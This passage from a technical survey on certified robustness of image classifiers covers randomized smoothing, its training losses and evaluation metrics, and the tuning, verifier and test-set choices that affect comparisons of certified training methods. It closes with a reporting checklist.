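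### Sampling, abstention and the meaning of 1 − α

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound from the count, which is at most p_A with probability at least 1 − α. They set α to 0.001.
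4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

With σ = 0.5, bounds of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 give radii of 0.13, 0.64 and 1.16. The second step needs fresh copies because a class may have led in the first 100 by chance.

Even a unanimous vote gives a finite radius. If all n copies agree, the bound is α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, the largest any image can have with that many copies.

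The probability 1 − α refers to the random noise drawn for one input. For each input, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure returns a radius within which g's prediction changes, so the expected number of false certificates over 10,000 test images is at most ten. These bounds no longer hold if an evaluator repeats the procedure with new noise until it succeeds. A certificate shows only that the prediction is stable. As with deterministic certificates, it counts towards certified accuracy only if the predicted class is the true label.

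The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, but a deployed system has to estimate the vote from a limited sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the two leading classes are too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain often by changing the input by slightly less than R, which pushes the top class's share of the vote close to one half.

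The requirement that p_A exceed 1/2 comes from replacing p_B, the runner-up's probability, with 1 − p_A in the full formula, R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). If σ is 0.5 and the top two classes have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.10, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29, while the simplified one certifies nothing. However, the full formula needs an upper bound on the runner-up's probability, and it is uncertain which class is the runner-up. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that earlier work split α between two bounds when it should have split it over all the classes. They recover some of the lost precision by grouping the rare classes together.

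Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) does the sampling in advance. It trains a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image, using cross-entropy against shares estimated by sampling, and then subtracts a safety offset, chosen on held-out images, from the top predicted probability. One pass through this network gives a radius, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 points of ordinary sampling. But the method bounds the error probability only on average over images drawn from the test distribution, not for each image, so the bound doesn't cover an image that an attacker has already altered.

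### Four training losses

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images usually gets poor certificates. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical l2 length of about 28, so noisy copies look very different from the training images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when training leaves out the noise.

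Write F_k(x) for the base network's softmax probability of class k, and F̂_k(x) for the average of F_k(x + δ) over the noise.

#### Cross-entropy on noisy inputs

Cohen and colleagues add fresh noise to every training image and minimise the ordinary loss:

L_noise = average of −ln F_y(x + δ)

The ln 2 rule gives this loss a direct link to the certificate. Each misclassified noisy copy has a loss of at least ln 2, so the true class's vote share is at least 1 − L_noise/ln 2. If L_noise is 0.1, the share is at least 0.856, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is at least 0.53. Any value below 0.347 guarantees the true class a majority. (This concerns the exact average over the noise. An estimate from a few copies proves nothing.)

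#### Attacking the smoothed classifier

Salman and colleagues combine noise with adversarial training in a method called SmoothAdv. The attack looks for the point x' in an l2 ball that maximises

−ln F̂_y(x') = −ln(average of F_y(x' + δ))

SmoothAdv's objective has to average the true class's probability over noisy copies before taking the logarithm. If the logarithm is taken first, the attack looks for points where the base network has a high average loss under noise, and a few badly misclassified copies can make that average high even where the smoothed classifier is right. Suppose there are two classes. At one point, the true class has probability 0.49 on every noisy copy, so the smoothed classifier is wrong. At another, it has probability 0.95 on nine copies in ten and 0.001 on the tenth, so the smoothed classifier is right. SmoothAdv's objective is 0.713 at the first point and 0.157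 at the second. The other objective is 0.713 at the first and 0.737 at the second, so an attack maximizing it would choose the second point, even though the smoothed classifier is right there. Cohen and colleagues had tried that version and found it ineffective.

PGD estimates the average from m noisy copies, and training then minimises cross-entropy on x' plus the same noise. Salman and colleagues used up to eight copies on CIFAR-10 but only one on ImageNet. The two objectives are identical with a single copy, so the ImageNet results can't show that the distinction matters in training. On CIFAR-10, more copies tended to give higher certified accuracy.

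#### Maximising a soft radius

Counting votes gives no gradient, so a trainer can't maximise the certified radius itself. MACER, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the average probabilities in place of the vote shares:

L_MACER = −ln F̂_y + λ × (σ/2) × max(0, γ − [Φ⁻¹(F̂_y) − Φ⁻¹(max F̂_k)]), with the inner maximum over all k other than y

The second term applies only to images that the averaged probabilities classify correctly. It rewards a larger soft radius until the bracket reaches γ. MACER needs no attack, so it takes less computation than SmoothAdv.

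The slope of the reward shrinks much more slowly than that of cross-entropy on confident images. Suppose there are two classes and every noisy copy gives the true class the same probability. As that probability rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the logit difference falls from 0.1 to 0.001, while the slope of the soft radius falls only from 0.51σ to 0.30σ. Below the cap, MACER therefore still has a substantial slope on images that the network already classifies almost perfectly.

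#### Consistency across noisy copies

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, penalise disagreement between the noisy copies of an image:

L_con = L_noise + λ × average of KL(F̂(x) ‖ F(x + δ)) + η × H(F̂(x))

KL is the divergence that TRADES also uses, and H is the entropy, which is zero when the average prediction puts all its probability on one class. If the true class has probability 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on another, the average is 0.7 and the divergence term is 0.118. If both copies had 0.7, the divergence term would be zero but the entropy would still be 0.611, so the entropy term is needed to push the shared prediction towards certainty. Neither added term uses the label, so only L_noise keeps the copies from agreeing on the wrong class.

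### The first comparisons

Salman and colleagues reported these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from the best network for that radius, so each row combines results from several networks.

| Training | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv with pre-training and unlabelled data | 81% | 63% | 37% | 29% | 18% |

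The loss probably doesn't account for the whole gain. Salman and colleagues chose their best results from a grid of several hundred settings. Later networks trained only with noise, using four noisy copies per image, reached 66.7% and 50.0% at the first two radii. But the gain at larger radii is too big to explain this way. Extra data helped mostly at small radii.

For a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 ball of radius 0.435 contains the l-infinity ball of radius 2/255. Salman and colleagues could therefore convert their l2 guarantees into 68.2% certified accuracy at 2/255, with 86.2% clean accuracy. Both figures are higher than those of the deterministic methods described earlier (about 65% and 80%). But the guarantee is probabilistic, and they chose the network from all those in the paper, including those trained with extra data. The conversion is also less effective at larger epsilon. At 8/255, it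 requires an l2 radius of 1.74, and their best networks certified about 25% at that radius, compared with about 35% for networks trained on interval bounds.

### Accuracy at small and large radii

The noise level σ has two opposite effects. Certifying a radius of 0.5 takes a vote share of 97.7% with σ = 0.25, 84.1% with σ = 0.5 and 69.1% with σ = 1. But more noise also hides more of the image, so fewer images reach a given share. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, give these results for noise-only training on CIFAR-10:

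| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |

The zeros come from the cap of 3.8σ and would appear even for a perfect network.

Changing the loss at a fixed σ has a similar effect. This table uses σ = 0.5 and adds CAT-RS, a 2023 method that applies different losses to easy and hard images. The second column is the average certified radius, with misclassified images counted as zero.

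| Loss | Average radius | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |

Every newer loss lowers accuracy at radius zero by three to six points and raises it at radius 1 by ten or more. In SmoothAdv, the size of the attack's ball controls this tradeoff. Salman and colleagues found that enlarging the ball lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones.

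### The case against average certified radius

Many researchers have ranked losses by average certified radius. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Seven, including those on MACER and consistency regularisation, claimed the best results on this measure even though their methods did not improve certified accuracy at some radii.

They object that the radius rises very steeply near a unanimous vote. Raising the true class's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. An image contributes nothing if its true class has less than half the votes, so raising that share from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't change the average. A loss can therefore score well by making the votes on easy images nearly unanimous while neglecting hard images.

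On a balanced two-class problem, a classifier that always returns the same class is right half the time, and its votes are always unanimous. With σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 samples, its average radius is 1.9, while a classifier with a vote share of 0.9 for the true class on every image has an average radius of about 1.3. Which classifier has the larger average radius can also depend on the number of samples. The constant classifier is ahead with 50 samples (0.565 to 0.544), behind with 100 (0.750 to 0.756) and ahead again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909).

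With ten classes the constant classifier is less of a problem, scoring only 0.19 at σ = 0.5. But noise doesn't affect its predictions, so increasing σ to 2 would raise its score to 0.76, about the same as CAT-RS's score in the table.

#### Training only for the score

To test whether neglecting hard images is enough, Sun and colleagues made three changes to noise-only training. After 60 or 70 epochs, they discarded images whose true class had a vote share below 0.4 or 0.5. They sampled the remaining images more often if they had larger estimated radii. They also searched for noise that would make the network err, keeping it the same length as the random draw, because random noise rarely causes errors on easy images.

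The resulting networks had the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, although training discarded 9%, 20% and 42% of the images. At σ = 0.25 and 0.5, the lead over CAT-RS was 0.002 and 0.003, about the size of the variation between runs. At σ = 1, the lead was clear, with an average radius of 0.844 compared with 0.815 for CAT-RS. On ImageNet, the method achieved 85% to 97% of the improvement that earlier methods made over noise-only training.

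This shows that a loss that isn't designed to make hard images robust can match the best published scores. It is weaker evidence that the older losses got their scores the same way. Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly each group of images affects the weights. The average gradient from easy images was 0.45 times that from hard ones under noise-only training and 4.28 times under CAT-RS. For SmoothAdv and consistency regularisation the ratios were 1.00 and 0.78, so ranking the methods by this ratio doesn't closely match ranking them by average radius.

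Ignoring hard images does not always reduce accuracy. With σ = 0.25, discarding them without making the other two changes left accuracy at radius zero almost unchanged (81.2% against 81.3%) and raised it by two to four percentage points at the larger radii. The search for harmful noise caused most of the loss in accuracy at small radii.

#### What to report instead

Sun and colleagues propose reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, with σ chosen separately for each. Applying this to their CIFAR-10 results gives:

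| Loss | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| MACER | 78.7% | 68.3% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 33.7% | 24.0% | 18.4% |
| Consistency | 75.8% | 67.4% | 57.5% | 35.9% | 22.9% | 16.6% |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 76.6% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% |

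The newer losses look better here than the criticism might suggest. Training with noise alone is best only at radius zero, and by radius 0.5 it is at least 5.9 points behind every other loss. Someone who needs a particular radius can choose σ to suit it, so the lower accuracy at small radii for a fixed σ matters much less. Sun and colleagues themselves say the field has made real progress. The figures for small radii could probably be higher, because the table includes only three values of σ, while SmoothAdv's 73% at radius 0.25 in the earlier comparison came from a grid that also included 0.12.

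They also propose publishing the distribution of vote shares, measured with a large number of samples. Anyone can then use it to calculate certified accuracy for a different sampling budget without running the network again. For example, certifying radius 0.5 with σ = 1, 100 samples and α = 0.01 requires a true vote share of about 0.81. Sun and colleagues' network exceeds that level on 31.6% of images, which is its expected certified accuracy. One network is better than another under every budget only if it has more images above every vote share from 0.5 to 1. In many pairs, neither network meets this condition, and a single average hides this.

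### Choosing the noise for each input

The best σ varies from image to image, so a smoothed classifier might do better by choosing it for each input. But the ordinary certificate then fails, because an attacker could change the chosen σ instead of attacking the vote directly. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball.

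They establish this with a second smoothed classifier, whose classes are the permitted noise levels. Its own noise is fixed and at least as large as the largest permitted level, so that it doesn't limit the radius unnecessarily. The first certification step gives a radius R_σ within which the chosen noise level stays the same, and the second gives the usual radius R_c for the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two. Either step can fail, so each is allowed an error probability of α/2 to keep the total at α.

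The loss for the network that selects σ should depend on how much certified radius a wrong choice loses. If an image's certified radii are 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three noise levels, only the middle level is useful. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the choice hardly matters. The training targets are therefore probabilities proportional to the exponential of each radius: 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14 for the first image and 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32 for the second. The loss is cross-entropy against these targets plus consistency regularisation, which enlarges R_σ.

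These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet, with 10,000 samples per certificate. Multiscale is an earlier method that also varies the noise by input.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

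Sun, Mao and Vechev report relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at the three middle radii, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At every radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels does better than dual smoothing, even though only the dual classifier was fine-tuned for the task. But with dual smoothing, a single classifier stays within about four points of σ = 0.5 up to radius 1.5 and still certifies 17% of images at radius 2. On CIFAR-10, certification took about 60% longer than with a fixed σ. For someone who knows in advance which radius matters, a fixed σ is simpler and, on these figures, more accurate.

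## Comparing verified results across losses

Comparing the certified accuracy of two networks isolates the effect of the loss only if everything else that affects accuracy is the same. Other choices can easily matter more than the loss. Each row of this table keeps the same type of loss and changes mainly one other thing. The tuning figures come from Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier figures from De Palma and colleagues' work on expressive losses, and the rest from De Palma.

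| What changes | Network | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, from 2/255 to 8/255 | CC-Dist, CIFAR-10 | 64.43% to 35.05% |
| Verifier, from CROWN to branch and bound | CC-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.37% to 63.78% |
| Tuning, including the weights within the loss | CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 57.11% to 60.94% |
| Test images, from the first 500 to all 10,000 | CC-Dist, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 32.6% to 27.88% |
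| Test images, from the first 500 to all 50,000 | CC-Dist, ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 5.6% to 13.96% |

By comparison, the best published results for SABR, MTL-IBP, CC-IBP, CC-Dist and AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 all lie between 63.8% and 65.2%.

Each of the two rows on test images describes a single network. A result on 500 ImageNet images would typically vary by about 1.5 points by chance, so a gap of more than eight points means the first 500 aren't a typical sample. The files may be sorted by class. On CIFAR-10, the results for the first 500 images and the full test set agree to within 0.3 points.

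Architecture matters as well. Kaulen and colleagues tried narrower, wider, shallower and deeper versions of the standard CNN-7 network at 2/255. The wide version did well for every loss, but more than half of the best SABR networks had the standard width. The verifier had only 300 seconds per image in this experiment, which may have favoured the smaller networks.

### How CTBENCH changed the rankings

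Mao, Balauca and Vechev built CTBENCH, a library and benchmark, to compare certified training methods under the same conditions. It implements every method consistently and, according to Kaulen and colleagues, tunes each one with a grid search of up to 250 evaluations to maximize certified accuracy.

This table lists earlier published results, then the CTBENCH results, then those from Kaulen and colleagues' own search. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

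| Setting | Loss | Earlier papers | CTBENCH | Later search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84%, 52.85% | 67.49%, 55.99% | 69.18%, 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52%, 53.97% | 67.60%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
| | SABR | 79.24%, 62.84% | 77.86%, 63.61% | 80.15%, 64.44% |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11%, 63.24% | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94%, 34.97% | 48.51%, 35.28% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
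| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29%, 33.38% | 48.25%, 32.59% | 52.47%, 34.41% |
| | SABR | 52.38%, 35.13% | 52.71%, 35.34% | 56.06%, 34.26% |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35%, 35.44% | 54.28%, 35.41% | 54.18%, 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92%, 17.87% | 26.77%, 19.82% | 32.12%, 21.60% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62%, 17.93% | 28.44%, 22.14% | 30.82%, 22.20% |
| | SABR | 28.85%, 20.46% | 30.58%, 20.96% | 42.10%, 27.42% |
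| | MTL-IBP | 37.56%, 26.09% | 35.97%, 27.73% | 39.75%, 30.67% |

CTBENCH raised most of the certified accuracies, and the older losses often gained more than the newer ones. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP shrank from 9.3 points to 7.3 in CTBENCH and to 3.6 in the later search. On TinyImageNet, SABR was ahead of CROWN-IBP in the earlier papers, behind it in CTBENCH, and ahead again by more than five points in the later search. The ranking depended on how each group tuned and trained the networks, so no single comparison could show which loss is better.

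Some of CTBENCH's gains in certified accuracy came with lower clean accuracy. At 2/255, the clean accuracy of its SABR and MTL-IBP networks was more than a point below that of the earlier networks, so neither set is better on both measures.

Figures copied from other papers can also be wrong. De Palma's table lists a certified accuracy of 53.97% at 2/255 for CTBENCH's CROWN-IBP network, while Kaulen and colleagues report 57.11%. The lower figure matches the one in the original CROWN-IBP paper, so it may be in the wrong row.

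### Comparing whole trade-offs

A loss with an adjustable weight can produce many networks. One of them is on the Pareto front if no other network in the comparison matches or beats it on both measures and beats it on at least one. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare these fronts instead of single networks. They built a front for each loss as follows:

1. An optimiser proposes a full set of training settings, including the weights in the loss, the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the radii for bounds and attacks.
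2. They train one network with those settings and estimate its certified accuracy with fast incomplete verifiers.
3. The optimiser uses all the results so far to choose settings that are likely to extend the front. It runs 100 trials from each of three random seeds, or 300 for each loss and benchmark.
4. α,β-CROWN verifies the networks on the combined front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Where several networks have almost the same results, it verifies only one of them.

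The fast verifiers make the search practical, but their estimates could rank networks incorrectly. Among the ten MTL-IBP networks on the front at 2/255, the rank correlation between the fast estimate and the final certified accuracy was only 0.33, compared with an average of 0.76 over all the losses and benchmarks. The search may therefore have discarded some networks that branch and bound would have certified well.

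#### What the fronts show

At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks are on the joint front of all four losses. SABR is stronger where clean accuracy is high, and MTL-IBP is stronger where certified accuracy is high. The difference is small on CIFAR-10, where one SABR network has 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy and the MTL-IBP network in the table has 79.87% and 64.54%. Someone who wants one network for general use would probably prefer the SABR one.

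The older losses also did much better than their published results. Kaulen and colleagues report that CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy at 2/255, but their table shows gains of 5.3 points in clean accuracy and 5.9 in certified accuracy over the original paper's network, which had a different architecture. Compared with CTBENCH, the gains are 8.7 points in clean accuracy and 3.8 in certified accuracy.

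The search also changed CROWN-IBP's loss, so tuning alone doesn't explain its results. CTBENCH trained on the verified loss alone after the warm-up, but Kaulen and colleagues restored the weight κ on the clean loss and found that it mattered in every setting. They also let the share of the linear bound fall during training. A high final share worked best at 2/255 and a share near zero at 8/255, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' earlier results. Results labeled "CROWN-IBP" in two papers can therefore come from different training losses.

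The size of an improvement also depends on the baseline. On TinyImageNet, the new SABR network beats CTBENCH's by 11.5 points in clean accuracy and 6.5 in certified accuracy. But De Palma lists an earlier SABR network with 38.68% clean and 25.85% certified accuracy, and the gains over that network are 3.4 and 1.6 points.

#### Little progress at 8/255

All four losses contribute to the joint front at 8/255, and the differences between them are small. Gowal and colleagues already reached 32.04% certified accuracy with IBP in 2018, and the best networks in the table reach about 35.4%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

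Their search may slightly understate what is possible there. It used batches of 512 images, four times the usual size for CIFAR-10, even though preliminary experiments had shown that larger batches hurt certified training. When they retrained De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network at 8/255 with the published settings, fast verifiers certified 32.33% instead of the reported 34.64%. Still, no ReLU network in these comparisons exceeds 36%.

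### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by their results on the test images. CTBENCH did so, as did De Palma, who followed earlier work to keep the comparison fair. This makes the reported accuracy too high, because some settings score well partly by suiting those particular images.

Kaulen and colleagues also chose networks on the test set in their main experiments, but they measured the effect. They repeated the search on CIFAR-10 using a fifth of the training images as a validation set, then evaluated the chosen networks on the test set. The fronts from the test-set search were better everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Training on fewer images might explain some of the gap, but one would expect choosing networks on the test set to produce a gap in this direction.

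Reporting only the best result from many settings can change how losses rank, because some losses benefit more than others. A loss with more settings to adjust, or a paper that tries more of them, has more chances to find a lucky result. Suppose 300 settings are equally good and their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of them will typically appear about 1.4 points better than average.

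A validation set doesn't remove random variation between training runs. Kaulen and colleagues trained each network once during the search, then retrained those on the front with three seeds. Averaged over the seeds, some of these settings were worse than others on both measures. The largest standard deviation between seeds was 0.5 points, so they treat only differences above 0.5 points as significant. This rule is lenient for single runs, because if each result has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two results has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

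### Verifiers and time limits

A timeout counts as a failure to certify, so the same network gets a lower certified accuracy if the verifier has less time or runs on a slower computer. De Palma and colleagues allowed 1,800 seconds per image for their expressive losses, and De Palma later allowed 600. Both studies used the OVAL verifier, while Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues ran their experiments on H100 graphics processors, and De Palma's ran on a mixture of older ones.

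Comparing losses may not require such long time limits. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 left the CIFAR-10 fronts almost unchanged. At 2/255, the total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208 for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. These are six- to sevenfold savings, although they describe the saving as more than tenfold. TinyImageNet needed a limit of about 250 seconds per image.

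Longer time limits still raised the certified accuracies, so a figure obtained with a limit of 100 seconds isn't comparable with one obtained with 1,000. A sensible compromise is to choose the settings with a short limit and verify the final networks with a long one. Reducing the number of trials harmed the results more than shortening the time limit. The fronts were usually close to their final shape after 50 trials per seed, but some important improvements appeared only after 75.

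If good settings for a loss are already known, producing a front takes less compute than the full search. Kaulen and colleagues kept De Palma and colleagues' settings for MTL-IBP and trained with 20 values of α. The full search produced fronts that were as good as these, and better in places at 2/255.

### Reading a row of results

A complete row contains clean, attacked and certified accuracy for the same network and test images. De Palma's averages for CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 are 81.59%, 70.62% and 64.43%. They divide 10,000 test images into four groups:

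| Group | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any attack | 1,841 |
| Correct at first, but misclassified under AutoAttack | 1,097 |
| Neither attacked successfully nor certified | 619 |
| Certified | 6,443 |

The 619 undecided images are the gap between attacked and certified accuracy, so true robust accuracy is between 64.43% and 70.62%.

A network is definitely more robust than CC-Dist on these images only if its certified accuracy is above CC-Dist's attacked accuracy of 70.62%, and definitely less robust only if its attacked accuracy is below CC-Dist's certified accuracy of 64.43%. CC-IBP meets neither condition, with a certified accuracy of 63.51% and an attacked accuracy of 69.03%. CC-Dist's higher certified accuracy means that the verifier can prove robustness on more images, and its higher attacked accuracy makes a real gain in robustness likely but not certain.

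### Two results for CC-Dist

When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist and got 59.80% at 2/255 instead of De Palma's 64.43%, they used AD-CERT's teacher and verifier as well as its settings. The attacked accuracies help explain the difference:

| Setting | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist, original | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19% |
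| | CC-Dist, rerun | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% | 10.17% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% | 3.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist, original | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35% |
| | CC-Dist, rerun | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% | 1.14% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% | 0.86% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist, original | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% | 4.69% |
| | CC-Dist, rerun | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% | 9.09% |
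| | AD-CERT | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% | 3.00% |

In the rerun at 2/255, certified accuracy fell by 4.6 points, but attacked accuracy fell by less than one point. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy fell by 4.0 points while attacked accuracy rose slightly. The retrained networks seem about as robust as the originals but harder to verify, at least with the verifier Melis and colleagues used.

They point out that the most important shared settings, the IBP weight and the l1 penalty on the network's weights, matched De Palma's, which leaves the teacher as the main difference. The two teachers had similar accuracies at 2/255. Melis and colleagues' teacher had 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% accuracy under attack, while De Palma's had 88.23% and 73.26%. But De Palma had trained several teachers and kept the one that produced the best CC-Dist network, a form of tuning that the rerun left out.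 The software and the verifier also differed. Running both verifiers on both networks would show how much of the gap comes from verification.

Each of the certified accuracies at 2/255 answers a different question:

- **64.43%** is the average of six runs with a teacher chosen for CC-Dist. De Palma got 63.51% from CC-IBP with the same code and verifier, so this pair is the best evidence for what distillation adds.
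- **59.80%** comes from one network with settings chosen for AD-CERT. It shows that CC-Dist can lose several points when its surroundings change, but not that the loss can do no better.
- **65.20%** for AD-CERT, set beside 59.80%, shows the effect of switching losses under those particular settings. It can't show which loss is better when each has its own best settings. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist could narrow the gap.

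The results also do not show which network is more robust. The true robust accuracy of the CC-Dist rerun is between 59.80% and 69.97%, and that range contains the range for AD-CERT.

### Comparing different families

SortNet, a different kind of network that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 in the l-infinity norm, so its margins give certificates without branch and bound. This table compares it with ReLU networks, giving clean and then certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP networks come from Kaulen and colleagues' search, and the CC-Dist and AD-CERT figures are the main results from their papers.

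| Network | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 67.72%, 56.94% | 54.84%, 40.39% | 25.69%, 18.18% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87%, 64.54% | 54.18%, 35.27% | 39.75%, 30.67% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55%, 64.60% | 55.13%, 35.52% | 43.78%, 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% | 40.06%, 28.19% |

At 8/255, SortNet certifies about five points more than the ReLU networks with similar clean accuracy. It is more robust than the CC-Dist and AD-CERT networks in the table, not just easier to verify, because its certified accuracy is higher than their accuracies under attack (36.80% and 36.69%). The adversarially trained teacher for CC-Dist has a much higher clean accuracy, 78.16%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 41.62%, so it can be at most 1.2 points more robust than SortNet.

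On TinyImageNet the order is reversed, and the ReLU networks are provably more robust. SortNet classifies only 25.69% of the images correctly without any attack, which is less than the certified accuracy of each ReLU network. At 2/255, the ReLU networks have certified accuracies about eight points higher than SortNet's, but SortNet could still be more robust, since its true robust accuracy could be as high as its clean accuracy of 67.72%.

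SortNet's result can't be credited to its training loss, because the architecture and the method of certification changed too. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at 8/255 and suggests trying distillation on Lipschitz networks, which would help separate the effect of the loss from that of the architecture.

On TinyImageNet, the older MTL-IBP loss, when thoroughly tuned, reached a higher certified accuracy than either distillation method, with about the same clean accuracy as AD-CERT. The comparison isn't strictly fair because the three papers used different amounts of tuning, but it shows that a new loss should be compared with a baseline tuned just as thoroughly.

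### A reporting checklist

A paper that credits a gain in certified accuracy to a loss should report:

- **The threat.** Give the norm and the epsilon for testing, and any larger radius used for bounds or attacks during training.
- **The network and data.** Give the architecture and its size, any extra training data, and any teacher, including how many teachers the authors tried.
- **The whole loss.** List every weight and how it changes during training, since a name such as CROWN-IBP doesn't determine them.
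- **The tuning.** State how many settings each loss received, including the baselines, and which images decided between them. Those images should not come from the test set.
- **Three accuracies.** Report clean, attacked and certified accuracy for the same network on the full test set, with the share of undecided images.
- **The verification.** Name the verifier and its version, the time limit, the hardware and the number of timeouts. Use the same ones for every loss.
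- **The variation between runs.** Train each main result several times, and give the mean and the spread.
- **More than one compromise.** Show several networks for each loss, from high clean accuracy to high certified accuracy.
- **The kind of guarantee.** For randomised smoothing, add the noise level, the number of samples and the error probability, and report certified accuracy at each radius instead of only the average certified radius.
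- **The trained weights.** Publish them so that others can rerun the attacks and verifiers without repeating the training.
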